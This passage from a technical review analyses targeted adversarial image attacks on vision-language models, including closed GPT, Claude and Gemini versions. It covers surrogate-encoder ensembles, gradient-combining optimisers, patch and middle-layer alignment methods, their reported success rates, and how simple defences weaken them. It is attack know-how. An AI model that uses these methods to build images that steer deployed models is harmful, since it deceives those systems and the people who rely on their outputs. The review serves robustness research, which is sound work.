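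Evidence from classifiers also gives no clear threshold. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared many convolutional networks and found CKA scores between 0.32 and 0.57, averaging 0.45. For some types of attack, a decision tree predicted transfer success with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data.

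They also found that similarity was highest in the early layers, lower in the middle, and rose again in some of the final layers. But feature-level attacks usually transfer best from middle layers, so an attacker can't pick a layer by similarity alone. The layer also has to contain features that affect the victim model's output.

Attacking several surrogate encoders at once may keep the unexplained part small. The image then has to be close to the target in every encoder, so features specific to one encoder are less useful.

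## How many surrogate encoders, and which ones, 2023–2026

The simplest way to attack several encoders with one image is to average their embedding-matching losses. For encoders f₁ to f_T and a target picture t, the attack maximises the average similarity

(1/T) Σ cos( fᵢ(x′), fᵢ(t) )

Averaging the similarities has the same effect as averaging their gradients. Averaging the embeddings doesn't generally work, because encoders can produce vectors of different dimensions, so X-Transfer (Huang et al.) averages the losses instead.

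### What averaging cancels

The table shows invented gradients for three pixels and two encoders. Each number is the change in similarity to the target, in thousandths, when the pixel gets one level brighter.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder 1 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Encoder 2 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

PGD keeps only the signs. If each pixel moves by one level, the two similarities change as follows.

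| Gradient used | Step for A, B and C | Change on encoder 1 | Change on encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder 1 alone | (+1, +1, +1) | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| Encoder 2 alone | (−1, +1, −1) | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| Average | (0, +1, −1) | +0.2 | +0.8 |

A step that uses only one encoder moves the image away from the target on the other encoder. The averaged step moves the image closer to the target on both, though less on each than that encoder's own step would.

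At pixel C, the encoders' gradients conflict, and the average has the same sign as encoder 2's gradient, which is larger. An encoder with large gradients at every pixel would dominate the whole attack. The attacker can prevent this by scaling the gradients to the same length or giving the encoders different weights. FOA-Attack, the method from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, adjusts the weights during the run.

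Averaging gradients over more encoders cancels their differences more reliably. Each gradient can be modeled as the sum of a part that all encoders share and an encoder-specific part that points in a random direction. Averaging T gradients then leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the encoder-specific part to about 1/√T of its length, or about a quarter with 16 encoders.

### The common-weakness optimiser

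Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that plain averaging becomes less effective in large ensembles. When they ran an ordinary momentum attack on up to 30 classifiers, the averaged gradient shrank towards zero as they added models. They call this gradient conflict, and suspect that the gradients of normally trained models point in almost random directions.

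Thirty unrelated gradients of length 1 have an average of length 0.18, but the sign function discards length, so a shorter average isn't necessarily a problem. The attack weakens only if the shared part is so small that leftover noise determines most of the signs. Liu and colleagues write that the conflict stops the optimisation completely, but their own momentum attack still succeeded more often with more surrogates, although it improved less than attacks designed for ensembles.

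One of those attacks is the common weakness attack (CWA), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Dong and colleagues used against Bard. In the account by Liu and colleagues, CWA tries to minimise

(1/T) Σ [ L(fᵢ(pᵢ), y) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ) ]

Here x is the adversarial image, pᵢ is the nearest minimum of surrogate i's loss, and Hᵢ describes how sharply the loss curves there. The second term estimates how much higher the loss is at x than at pᵢ.

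For a single pixel, suppose two surrogates have their minima at 2 and 4, and the attack settles on 3. With a curvature of 1, the second term is ½ · 1 · 1² = 0.5 for each surrogate. It falls to 0.05 if the curvature is 0.1, and to 0.005 if the curvature is 1 but the minima are at 2.9 and 3.1. CWA therefore favours images where the surrogates' minima are close together and the loss is flat around them. A victim's minimum will probably be somewhere else, and flatness limits how much the loss rises when the image misses it.

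Calculating every pᵢ and Hᵢ would be far too expensive, since Hᵢ has one entry for every pair of pixel values. CWA gets a similar effect from the order of its updates:

1. Calculate one surrogate's gradient, scale it to length 1, add it to a running momentum and take a small step.
2. Do the same with the next surrogate, starting from the image that the previous step produced, and continue through the whole ensemble.
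3. Treat the total movement of the round as a single gradient, add it to a second momentum, and take an ordinary sign step within the pixel budget.

Going through the surrogates one after another is not equivalent to averaging. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two surrogates' losses, and H₁ and H₂ the curvatures at the current image. After a small step −βg₁, the second surrogate's gradient is about g₂ − βH₂g₁, so moving against it adds βH₂g₁ to the usual movement. The opposite order adds βH₁g₂. The average of the two extra terms is

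½β (H₂g₁ + H₁g₂) = ½β ∇(g₁ · g₂)

which points towards images where the two gradients agree more. Scaling the gradients to length 1 makes the dot product a cosine similarity, so neither surrogate can raise it merely by having a large gradient.

Liu and colleagues combine CWA with a transformation that randomly alters the image's frequencies before each gradient calculation. On three victims and two target classes, this raised the success rate by 6 to 26 percentage points over CWA with momentum alone. Input transformations therefore help large ensembles too, and the results below are partly due to them.

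### How success grows with the number of surrogates

The main scaling experiment used classifiers and an output loss. Liu and colleagues collected 64 ImageNet classifiers, drew random sets of 1 to 64, and attacked each set with cross-entropy for 40 steps and a budget of 8. They used 100 photographs, five target classes and seven victims with architectures that were not in the ensemble. Their results fit the formula

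success rate = α · log T + C

so each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of points. If one surrogate gave 10% and each doubling added 10 points, 64 surrogates would give 70%. The last 10 of those points would require 32 additional models, while the first 10 would require only one.

The slope α depends on the victim's architecture, and C also depends on the target and the attack's settings. The fit is good but not exact, with mean squared errors that correspond to a typical miss of 5 to 6 points. Results for small ensembles varied a lot depending on which models they contained. The line must also flatten before it reaches 100%, and in untargeted tests Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2 to keep the attack below that limit.

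The paper also argues theoretically that if surrogates and victims are independent draws from the same population of models, the distance between the image the attack finds and the ideal one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of surrogates, and the excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T. It acknowledges that its classifiers aren't independent, since they were all trained on ImageNet. The theory gives a reason to expect that more surrogates will improve the attack, but the logarithmic formula comes only from the measurements.

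The trend also held for defended classifiers. Enlarging the ensemble raised success by more than 20 points on adversarially trained models and by more than 30 on DiffPure, a defence that cleans the image with a diffusion model. Images made on the classifiers also fooled three open VLMs more often as the ensemble grew, though the slope varied widely between models.

### What held for closed models

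To attack closed models, Liu and colleagues replaced the classifiers with CLIP encoders and matched the adversarial image's embedding to that of a target picture. Success again rose with the number of surrogates, but they used at most 12, a much smaller range than in the classifier experiment.

The next table shows the results with all 12 encoders. The first six numeric columns use a budget of 16 and the last uses 8. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the victim's description mentioned the target, even if it also mentioned the original object.

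| Victim | Cat | Ship | Deer | Bird | Car | Average | Average, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 91% | 89% | 97% | 52% | 86% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 79% | 74% | 80% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 82% | 82% | 83% | 50% | 78% | 32% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 98% | 91% | 92% | 97% | 54% | 86% | 58% |

The paper's headline figure of over 90% on GPT-4o applies to three of the five targets. "Car" was the hardest target for every victim, and the gap between "car" and "cat" is larger than any gap between victims. Halving the budget lowered scores by 29 to 46 points on average.

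These rates come from one ensemble size, so they don't show how much the extra encoders contributed. The growth curve does show this, but Liu and colleagues measured it with a budget of 8 and a stricter criterion, which counts an attack as failed if the description mentions noise or poor image quality. Success under that criterion exceeded 30% for most targets.

### Choosing encoders at each step

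Using every surrogate at every step takes more compute as the ensemble grows. X-Transfer uses less by choosing only k encoders from a larger collection at each step. Huang and colleagues built collections of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP encoders and set k to 4, 8 and 16 respectively. The attack produces one universal perturbation, with a budget of 12, that pushes any image's embedding away from that of the clean image.

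The selection rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best slot machines while playing them. Each encoder gets the score

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity between the altered and original embeddings, nᵢ is the number of times the attack has chosen encoder i, and n is the total number of choices. A high Rᵢ means the perturbation hasn't yet fooled that encoder. The square root favours encoders that the attack has rarely tried. The table gives three invented encoders after 400 choices.

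| | Rᵢ | Times chosen | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 0.80 | 60 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| Encoder B | 0.50 | 60 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Encoder C | 0.50 | 15 | 0.89 | 1.39 |

With k = 2, the next step would use C and A. This amounts to an extreme form of ensemble weighting, in which the encoders chosen at each step get equal weight and the others get none.

X-Transfer's main advantage over a fixed set is that it uses less compute. Huang and colleagues compared it with fixed sets drawn from the collection of 16 encoders and balanced across architectures. The best fixed set included all 16. X-Transfer performed about as well with one encoder per step, because the encoder changed from step to step. That run took 0.3 GPU days, compared with 8.0 for the full set.

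Rotating through many encoders improves the attack much more than choosing carefully among them. An attack on a single encoder had an average success rate of 48.4%. With the collection of 16, random choice raised this to 66.9% and the bandit rule to 69.2%, so random rotation accounts for 18.5 of the 20.8 points gained. Huang and colleagues' measure of which encoders still resist the attack matters more than the exact selection rule, since a simpler rule with the same measure reached 69.0%. Both matter much less than the size of the collection, although Huang and colleagues call the measure the main driver of the attack's success.

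### Diminishing returns

The X-Transfer results also allow a rough check on the logarithmic trend. Success here means the relative drop in the victim's performance. The first results column averages nine CLIP encoders over eight image-classification datasets, and the other columns are for captions of COCO photographs.

| Encoders in the collection | CLIP victims | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
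| 1 | 48.4% | 18.9% | 9.4% | 12.3% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 44.8% | 21.0% | 23.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 52.9% | 24.2% | 24.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 29.6% | 28.6% |

On the CLIP victims, the first four doublings of the number of encoders added an average of 5.2 points each, the fifth added 4.4 and the sixth only 2.0. Success was close to 100% on some datasets, but it also levelled off on ImageNet, at 62.8% with 32 encoders and 63.4% with 64. Gains on captioning did not slow in this way. On VizWiz, however, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, the attack worked slightly better with 32 encoders than with 64 against all four VLMs in the study.

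The collections differed in composition as well as size, which may explain some of this. The largest adds several very large encoders, including EVA01-G/14, which belongs to the same family as the encoder that BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use. The victims' own encoders were excluded. BLIP-2's 11-point jump at the last doubling may therefore reflect the addition of a surrogate more closely related to its encoder, as well as the larger number of surrogates.

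Perturbations also become easier for people to recognise as ensembles grow. Liu and colleagues found features of the target in them, such as fur for cats and antlers for deer, which suggests that the ensemble preserves features many models share. But an encoder may not associate a pattern with the object a person sees in it. X-Transfer's untargeted perturbations resemble buildings, for example, but CLIP encoders associate some of them with cheese.

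### Variety and number

Adding encoders helps less if they share the same peculiarities. Suppose the peculiar parts of their gradients all have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of ρ to each other. The squared length of their average is then

ρ + (1 − ρ)/T

With four unrelated encoders (ρ = 0), this is 0.25. With 64 related encoders (ρ = 0.3), it is 0.31. In this simple model, four unrelated encoders therefore cancel more than 64 related ones, and adding more encoders with ρ = 0.3 cannot bring the result below 0.3.

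Public encoders are often closely related, so a group of surrogates represents an image in fewer independent ways than its size suggests. Of the 12 CLIP models that Liu and colleagues used against closed systems, 11 are vision transformers and 7 were trained on the same dataset, LAION-2B. X-Transfer's collection of 32 encoders includes three pairs saved one epoch apart.

Variety helps an ensemble only if it brings the ensemble closer to the victim. X-Transfer's collection of 16 encoders has four each of ResNets, ConvNeXts (a newer convolutional design), smaller vision transformers and larger vision transformers. Its collection of 32 is less even, with 23 transformers, yet it transferred better. Seven of the nine CLIP victims were transformers, and Huang and colleagues found that ResNet surrogates transferred poorly to transformers, while transformer surrogates also worked on ResNets. Replacing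 some transformers with ResNets would therefore make the ensemble more varied but could easily make it worse.

The encoders that X-Transfer chose most often were mostly vision transformers, which were harder to fool, but they had been trained on several different datasets. This also suggests that variety in training data may be more useful than variety in architecture, although Huang and colleagues didn't vary one while holding the other fixed.

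Using many surrogates isn't enough for transfer when the loss depends on parts that the models don't share. Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer to outside models when they attacked eight VLMs through their generated text, while three different vision encoders were enough for some success on Bard.

### The sets behind recent attacks

Most recent attacks on closed models use far fewer surrogates than the scaling studies do. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRAFAttack and listed the default surrogate sets of several other attacks.

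| Attack | Surrogate encoders |
|---|---|
| M-Attack and FOA-Attack | CLIP ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-g/14 |
| M-Attack-v2 | The same three and a second ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-2B |
| MPCAttack and PRAFAttack | The first three, DINOv2-base and InternVL3-1B |

M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack are both from 2026. DINOv2 was trained on images without text, and InternVL3-1B is a small open VLM whose vision encoder serves as the surrogate. Each encoder adds a kind of training that the CLIP models lack.

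Wang and colleagues also added the extra encoders to three older attacks without changing the attacks' losses. Each attack ran on 1,000 image pairs with a budget of 16. The table gives targeted success rates on open VLMs with the default encoder set and with DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B added.

| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.8% → 65.2% | 56.8% → 69.1% | 72.3% → 76.8% |
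| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 59.4% → 70.1% | 63.4% → 74.9% | 78.7% → 81.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 66.6% → 75.0% | 71.7% → 78.8% | 81.7% → 82.6% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 63.1% → 70.6% | 65.9% → 75.5% | 77.6% → 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.9% → 61.4% | 56.6% → 69.6% | 70.9% → 75.5% |
| InternVL3-78B | 43.1% → 66.1% | 48.2% → 67.2% | 65.3% → 76.2% |

The new encoders helped in all 18 cases. On the first five victims, M-Attack and FOA-Attack gained about 10 points on average, and M-Attack-v2 gained about 3. M-Attack-v2 had less room to improve and already used a fourth CLIP model.

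Every attack gained the most on InternVL3-78B. This model belongs to the same family as InternVL3-1B, so the attacks may benefit from features the two models share. But gains on InternVL3.5-14B, from the next generation of that family, were no larger than those on the unrelated victims. Attacks on InternVL3-78B also started with the lowest success rates, which left the most room for improvement.

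The experiment can't separate the effect of using more varied encoders from the effect of using more encoders, because M-Attack and FOA-Attack went from three to five. A direct test would compare adding DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B with adding two more CLIP models. Adding only DINOv2 would also help, because the result for InternVL3-78B would then not depend on a surrogate from the same family.

Using a small set of encoders better can help more than adding encoders. M-Attack-v2 with its default CLIP models outperformed M-Attack with the five-encoder set on every victim model except InternVL3-78B, where it trailed by less than a point.

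### Robust surrogates and hardened encoders

A vision encoder made more robust by adversarial training can serve as a surrogate. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a VLM with a more robust vision encoder is harder to fool, but that adversarial images made on robust encoders transfer better to other VLMs.

Results for classifiers are consistent with this. With the logit loss, targeted attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded 26.1% of the time when the surrogate was the robust ResNet-50 in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, and 9.4% of the time when it was the ordinary ResNet-50 that Zhao, Liu and Larson used. These are separate studies, so the difference may not be entirely due to the surrogate.

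Ordinary encoders respond to many faint patterns that a robust encoder learns to ignore during adversarial training. An attack on a robust encoder has to change the features it still uses after this training, which other models are more likely to share. This explanation is consistent with the suspicion that ordinary models have nearly random gradients, and with X-Transfer's tendency to select encoders that are hard to fool. If this explanation is right, one robust encoder could partly replace a larger ensemble.

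The evidence from VEAttack is narrower than the targeted results on closed models. Its attack is untargeted, uses budgets of 2 and 4, and counts any loss of performance as success. The main experiments also use the victim's own vision encoder, so only the tests on VLMs with other encoders measure transfer. It remains unclear whether a robust surrogate is equally helpful for steering a closed model towards a chosen picture.

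None of this is a reason for a company to stop hardening its own product's encoder if it keeps the weights private, since outsiders can't use that encoder as a surrogate. Publishing a hardened encoder gives developers who adopt it a more robust VLM, but those who keep ordinary encoders may face stronger attacks. The release could do more harm than good if few developers switch.

Hardened encoders also need to be tested against stronger attacks than those built with a few ordinary encoders. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, attacks built with large ensembles of ordinary classifiers made substantial progress against adversarially trained ones, and a robust surrogate may be even more effective against a robust victim. The type of perturbation also matters, since Huang and colleagues found that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders were more vulnerable to visible patches, and to perturbations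 limited in total size, than to perturbations limited at each pixel.

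## Patch and middle-layer alignment against closed models, 2025–2026

M-Attack (2025) is the baseline for most recent attacks on closed models. The attacker supplies a photograph to alter and a target picture. At each step, M-Attack takes a random crop of the altered photograph and enlarges it. It then raises the cosine similarity between the crop's global embedding and that of a crop of the target, averaged over three CLIP encoders. Because the crop keeps changing, the perturbation has to suggest the target in many parts of the photograph. The loss is still the image-to-image matching loss from 2023, which uses only the final global embedding.

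Most of M-Attack's successors keep the crops and add comparisons between patches, between middle layers, or both.

### Matching patches by optimal transport

FOA-Attack, also from 2025, keeps the global match and adds a loss on the final layer's patch tokens, which retain more local detail. It sorts each image's patch tokens into K clusters, averages each cluster, and uses optimal transport to decide which clusters to compare. It doesn't just compare patches at the same position because the target's main object may be in a different part of the picture.

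Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, an October 2026 extension of FOA-Attack, sets out the calculation. Each cluster in the altered image supplies 1/K of the material, and each target cluster receives 1/K. Moving material from cluster i to target cluster j costs 1 minus their cosine similarity, written c_ij. The plan P, whose entries P_ij can't be negative, minimises

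Σ P_ij · c_ij

while every row and every column of P adds up to 1/K. The table gives invented costs for two clusters in each image.

| Cost | Target's kite | Target's grass |
|---|---|---|
| Altered image, cluster 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Altered image, cluster 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Both clusters are closest to the kite, so a rule that picked the nearest partner would ignore the grass. With two clusters, the plan has only one free number, the amount p that cluster 1 sends to the kite. Cluster 1 then sends 0.5 − p to the grass, and cluster 2 sends 0.5 − p to the kite and p to the grass. The total cost is

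0.2p + 0.3(0.5 − p) + 0.4(0.5 − p) + 0.9p = 0.35 + 0.4p

The minimum-cost plan has p = 0 and a cost of 0.35. It pairs cluster 1 with the grass and cluster 2 with the kite. The kite is also the best match for cluster 1, but cluster 2 has no other good match.

The attack uses a softened version of this problem, which the Sinkhorn algorithm solves quickly by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns. With the extension's softening strength of 0.1, the plan puts a weight of about 0.44 on each of the two chosen pairs and 0.06 on each of the others. The attack then changes the pixels to raise each pair's similarity in proportion to its weight.

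### Relaxing the plan

The fixed amounts force every cluster to match something, even if the target contains nothing like it. Suppose cluster 1 has matching costs of 0.2 and 0.4 with the two target clusters, while cluster 2, a patch of background, has a cost of 0.9 with both. Cluster 2 still receives half the weight in the plan.

The October 2026 version, IAU-FOA, replaces the fixed amounts with penalties for departing from them, which makes the transport "unbalanced". It also scales the penalty for each cluster in the altered image by that cluster's best similarity to any target cluster, relative to the average. In the example, with IAU-FOA's default settings, ordinary unbalanced transport cuts the background's share of the plan from 50% to about 12%, and the scaled penalty cuts it to about 2%.

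Ignoring poor matches should reduce misleading gradients, but the clusters that match worst may be the ones that most need to change, since the source photograph in a targeted attack usually has little in common with the target. The paper's mathematical argument doesn't establish whether ignoring them helps, because it compares balanced transport with matching every cluster equally to every other. It also relies on the assumption that raising the similarity of the correct pairs helps on the victim model.

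IAU-FOA changes both the transport plan and the gradient calculation. At each step, it averages the gradients from five copies of the altered image, with brightness scaled by factors from 0.25 to 4 and random changes to the colour balance. A higher success rate than FOA-Attack's therefore wouldn't show that the new plan is better.

### Comparing how patches differ

FRA-Attack, from *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, keeps optimal transport but replaces the clusters with frequency components of the patch tokens. Its developers argue that a cluster average mostly repeats what the global embedding already contains. For P patch tokens e₀ to e_{P−1}, component k is

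F_k = Σ eₙ · cos( π(n + ½)k / P )

For two patches with activations e₀ and e₁, the components are F₀ = e₀ + e₁ and F₁ = 0.71(e₀ − e₁). An activation of 5 in both patches gives F₀ = 10 and F₁ = 0, while activations of 5 and 1 give 6 and 2.8. The higher components therefore leave out what all patches share and keep the differences between them. FRA-Attack drops components 0 to 9, selects the ten largest of the rest, and matches them to the target's.

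FRA-Attack also filters the pixel gradient before taking its sign. The filter keeps slow changes across the image and weakens rapid ones, on the theory that rapid changes are more specific to the surrogate. It keeps about 35% of the gradient at half the maximum frequency.

### Adding middle layers

ILA and its successors had moved the loss to a middle layer in classifiers. *SGHA-Attack* does something similar in CLIP and also uses several target pictures. A text-to-image model generates a pool of pictures from the target caption, and the attack selects the five most similar to the caption according to the surrogate. It weights them by a softmax with a temperature of 5. Two pictures whose similarities to the caption differ by 0.05 get weights that differ by only 1%, so the target is almost the kind of plain average that Inkawhich and colleagues had suggested.

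SGHA-Attack matches this average at the final layer and at layers 7, 9 and 11 of the 12 in CLIP ViT-B/32. At each of the three earlier layers, it compares the CLS token and the mean of all patch tokens. Taking the mean avoids having to pair patches but discards their arrangement. The attack also pulls the image towards the caption at all four layers.

PRAFAttack, by Wang and colleagues, chooses its layers separately for each pair of images. It first calculates the pixel gradient of the global loss on the unaltered photograph. It then calculates the gradient of a loss on the mean patch token at each candidate layer, and ranks the layers by the cosine similarity of their gradients to the global one. A high similarity means that matching that layer would change the pixels in nearly the same way as matching the final embedding. The attack uses the layers ranked first, third and fifth, which worked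 better than the top three, possibly because the top layers are often adjacent and add little to each other.

At the chosen layers, PRAFAttack compares patches at the same position and keeps only the 60% that already match best. If five patches have similarities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1, the patch loss uses the first three and equals 1 − 1.6/3, or about 0.47. This takes much less computation than optimal transport, but it can't match an object to the same object elsewhere in the picture. PRAFAttack took 109 seconds per image in the developers' tests, compared with 245 for FOA-Attack and 105 for M-Attack.

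The target also changes during the attack. The first 100 steps use a version reduced to 56 × 56 pixels and then enlarged, the next 100 use 112 × 112, and the last 100 use the full 224 × 224. The coarse versions are meant to make the attack match the target's main content before its fine detail.

### Results on closed models

Wang and colleagues tested these attacks in 2026 on 1,000 pairs of images, using 300 steps, a perturbation budget of 16 and a caption-similarity threshold of 0.5. M-Attack-v2 averages gradients over several crops, and MPCAttack combines features from several kinds of encoder.

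| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | PRAFAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 71.2% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 27.6% | 36.9% | 38.3% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 46.9% | 63.0% | 72.9% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 32.1% | 43.8% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 50.7% | 64.5% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 59.1% | 70.2% | 72.4% | 76.5% |

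All five attacks were much less successful on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, but more successful on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6. A newer version of a model is therefore not always harder to fool. PRAFAttack had the highest success rate on every victim model, and its lead over MPCAttack ranged from 2 percentage points on Claude 4.6 to 22 on GPT-5.4.

FRA-Attack's developers ran a similar test in 2026, also with 1,000 pairs and a budget of 16. All attacks used the same three CLIP encoders.

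| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-v2 | FRA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 30.9% | 41.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 27.3% | 37.9% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 51.3% | 64.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.1% | 49.2% | 62.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 30.9% | 47.5% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9% | 47.5% | 65.9% | 67.4% |

Turning on the victim model's step-by-step reasoning made little difference. FRA-Attack succeeded 46.1% of the time on the reasoning version of GPT-5.4, 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. Its developers suggest that the attack corrupts what the model sees and that later reasoning can't repair the damage.

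SGHA-Attack's closed-model test used older victim models and only 100 pairs. It ran 100 steps at a perturbation budget of 8 and 300 steps at a budget of 16. The table gives targeted success rates. The attack without crops matches the global embedding of a single generated picture.

| Budget | Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Global match without crops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
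| 8 | M-Attack | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| 8 | SGHA-Attack | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| 16 | Global match without crops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | M-Attack | 47% | 45% | 7% |
| 16 | SGHA-Attack | 79% | 67% | 26% |

The October 2026 IAU-FOA paper lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash among its victim models. Its average success rate isn't comparable with the rates in these tables because the victim models are different.

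Simple image processing removes some of these gains. On four open models, JPEG compression cut PRAFAttack's average success rate from 88.6% to 70.1% and MPCAttack's from 81.8% to 67.8%, narrowing PRAFAttack's lead from 7 points to 2. After the images were cleaned with DiffPure, PRAFAttack's success rate was 42.7% and M-Attack's was 13.8%. A light blur reduced FRA-Attack's success rate to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 3% on GPT-5.4 in a test on 100 pairs.

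### How the similarity threshold changes the results

The judge is a language model that compares the two descriptions. Its instructions define a score of 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, 0.8 to 0.9 as the same subject with highly related descriptions, and 1.0 as nearly identical meaning. A description can therefore count as a success at 0.5 even if it gets little right beyond the main subject.

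The table shows how the success rates on GPT-4o change when Wang and colleagues raise the threshold. The attacks, images and answers are the same in every column.

| Attack | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 68.1% | 47.8% | 38.3% | 22.4% | 6.4% |
| FOA-Attack | 71.2% | 52.4% | 43.1% | 24.8% | 6.4% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 83.9% | 69.5% | 59.3% | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| MPCAttack | 87.9% | 70.9% | 61.3% | 38.3% | 11.0% |
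| PRAFAttack | 92.5% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 54.3% | 20.6% |

M-Attack's success rate falls from 22.4% at a similarity threshold of 0.8 to 6.4% at 0.9, less than a tenth of its rate at 0.5. FOA-Attack no longer beats M-Attack at 0.9, and MPCAttack falls slightly behind M-Attack-v2 at 0.8. On GPT-5.4, PRAFAttack's rate falls from 60.8% at 0.5 to 3.0% at 0.9, so it usually conveys the target image's subject but rarely the whole scene.

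On GPT-4o, PRAFAttack succeeds 1.4 times as often as M-Attack at a threshold of 0.5 and 3.2 times as often at 0.9, but its lead shrinks from 24 to 14 percentage points. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that PRAFAttack's advantage is more pronounced under strict thresholds therefore depends on measuring that advantage as a ratio.

A low threshold can also count answers that have nothing to do with the attack. In the FRA-Attack tests, four older attacks had success rates of 0% to 9% on the closed models at a threshold of 0.3, but 54% to 68% on the open model Gemma 3 27B. The attacks are unlikely to work so well on one model and almost nowhere else. More likely, Gemma describes many different pictures in similar words, or the judge gives its descriptions some credit whatever they contain. Comparing descriptions of unaltered photographs with those of the targets would show how high the score is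 without any attack.

When the same attacks were scored by keyword matching, GPT-5.4's descriptions contained at least one target keyword in 73% of cases for FRA-Attack and 72% for M-Attack-v2. FRA-Attack had a clear lead only when every keyword had to appear, at 20% to 11%.

### How much of the improvement comes from the loss

The largest gain in these tests probably comes from cropping rather than a new loss. In the SGHA-Attack test on GPT-4o, with a perturbation budget of 16, M-Attack produced the target 47% of the time, while global matching without crops never did. If both attacks used the same three encoders, as the protocol suggests, cropping accounts for nearly all of this difference.

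FOA-Attack's patch loss adds much less. Wang and colleagues tested FOA-Attack and M-Attack with the same three encoders, budget, number of steps and type of crop. FOA-Attack led by an average of 4.6 points on the six closed models and 4.1 points on six open ones. When both attacks used five encoders, the lead on the open models was 4.5 points. In the FRA-Attack tests, FOA-Attack led by an average of 4.8 points on the six closed models used there.

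FOA-Attack also changes how much weight each encoder gets during the run, so these 4 to 5 points combine the effects of the weighting and the patch loss. The weighting may matter little, though. In the version that FRA-Attack borrows, each weight depends on the ratio of an encoder's current loss to its previous one. If one of three encoders cuts its loss by 10% in a step and the other two cut theirs by 1%, the weights become 0.94, 1.03 and 1.03. The random crops can cause larger changes, but unless they do so often, most of the gain should come from the patch loss.

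PRAFAttack's advantage over M-Attack is partly due to its encoders. On the six open models, PRAFAttack leads M-Attack by 31 points on average when each uses its default encoders. Giving M-Attack the same five encoders as PRAFAttack reduces the lead to 20 points. With these encoders, PRAFAttack also leads FOA-Attack by 15 points and M-Attack-v2 by 9. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison only on open models, so it doesn't show how much the encoders contribute to PRAFAttack's lead over these three attacks on closed models.

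The best evidence for using middle layers is an ablation of PRAFAttack that keeps the encoders, budget and crops fixed. The table gives success rates on 100 pairs. The average also includes two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-13B.

| Version of PRAFAttack | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 69% | 76% | 76% | 81.4% |
| Without coarse targets | 68% | 70% | 69% | 77.6% |
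| Without the patch filter | 64% | 73% | 68% | 76.2% |
| Without layer selection | 36% | 51% | 60% | 62.8% |

Removing the layer selection appears to remove the middle-layer loss, because the attack then has no layers to match. This lowers the average success rate by 19 points and the rate on GPT-5.4 by 33, far more than chance would explain with 100 pairs. The remaining attack succeeds about as often on GPT-5.4 as M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack, which also use only the final layer. The other two changes have small effects that could partly be chance.

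Patch tokens were more useful than the CLS token at these middle layers. With the total weight of the middle-layer loss held constant, matching only patches gave an average success rate of 91.8% on four open models, compared with 86.8% for matching only the CLS token. The best mix put three quarters of the weight on patches and reached 93.8%. All versions also kept the final global loss, so the experiments support adding middle-layer patch matching to that loss, not replacing it.

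The frequency loss in FRA-Attack has a smaller effect. The next table shows what happens when the developers remove one part at a time.

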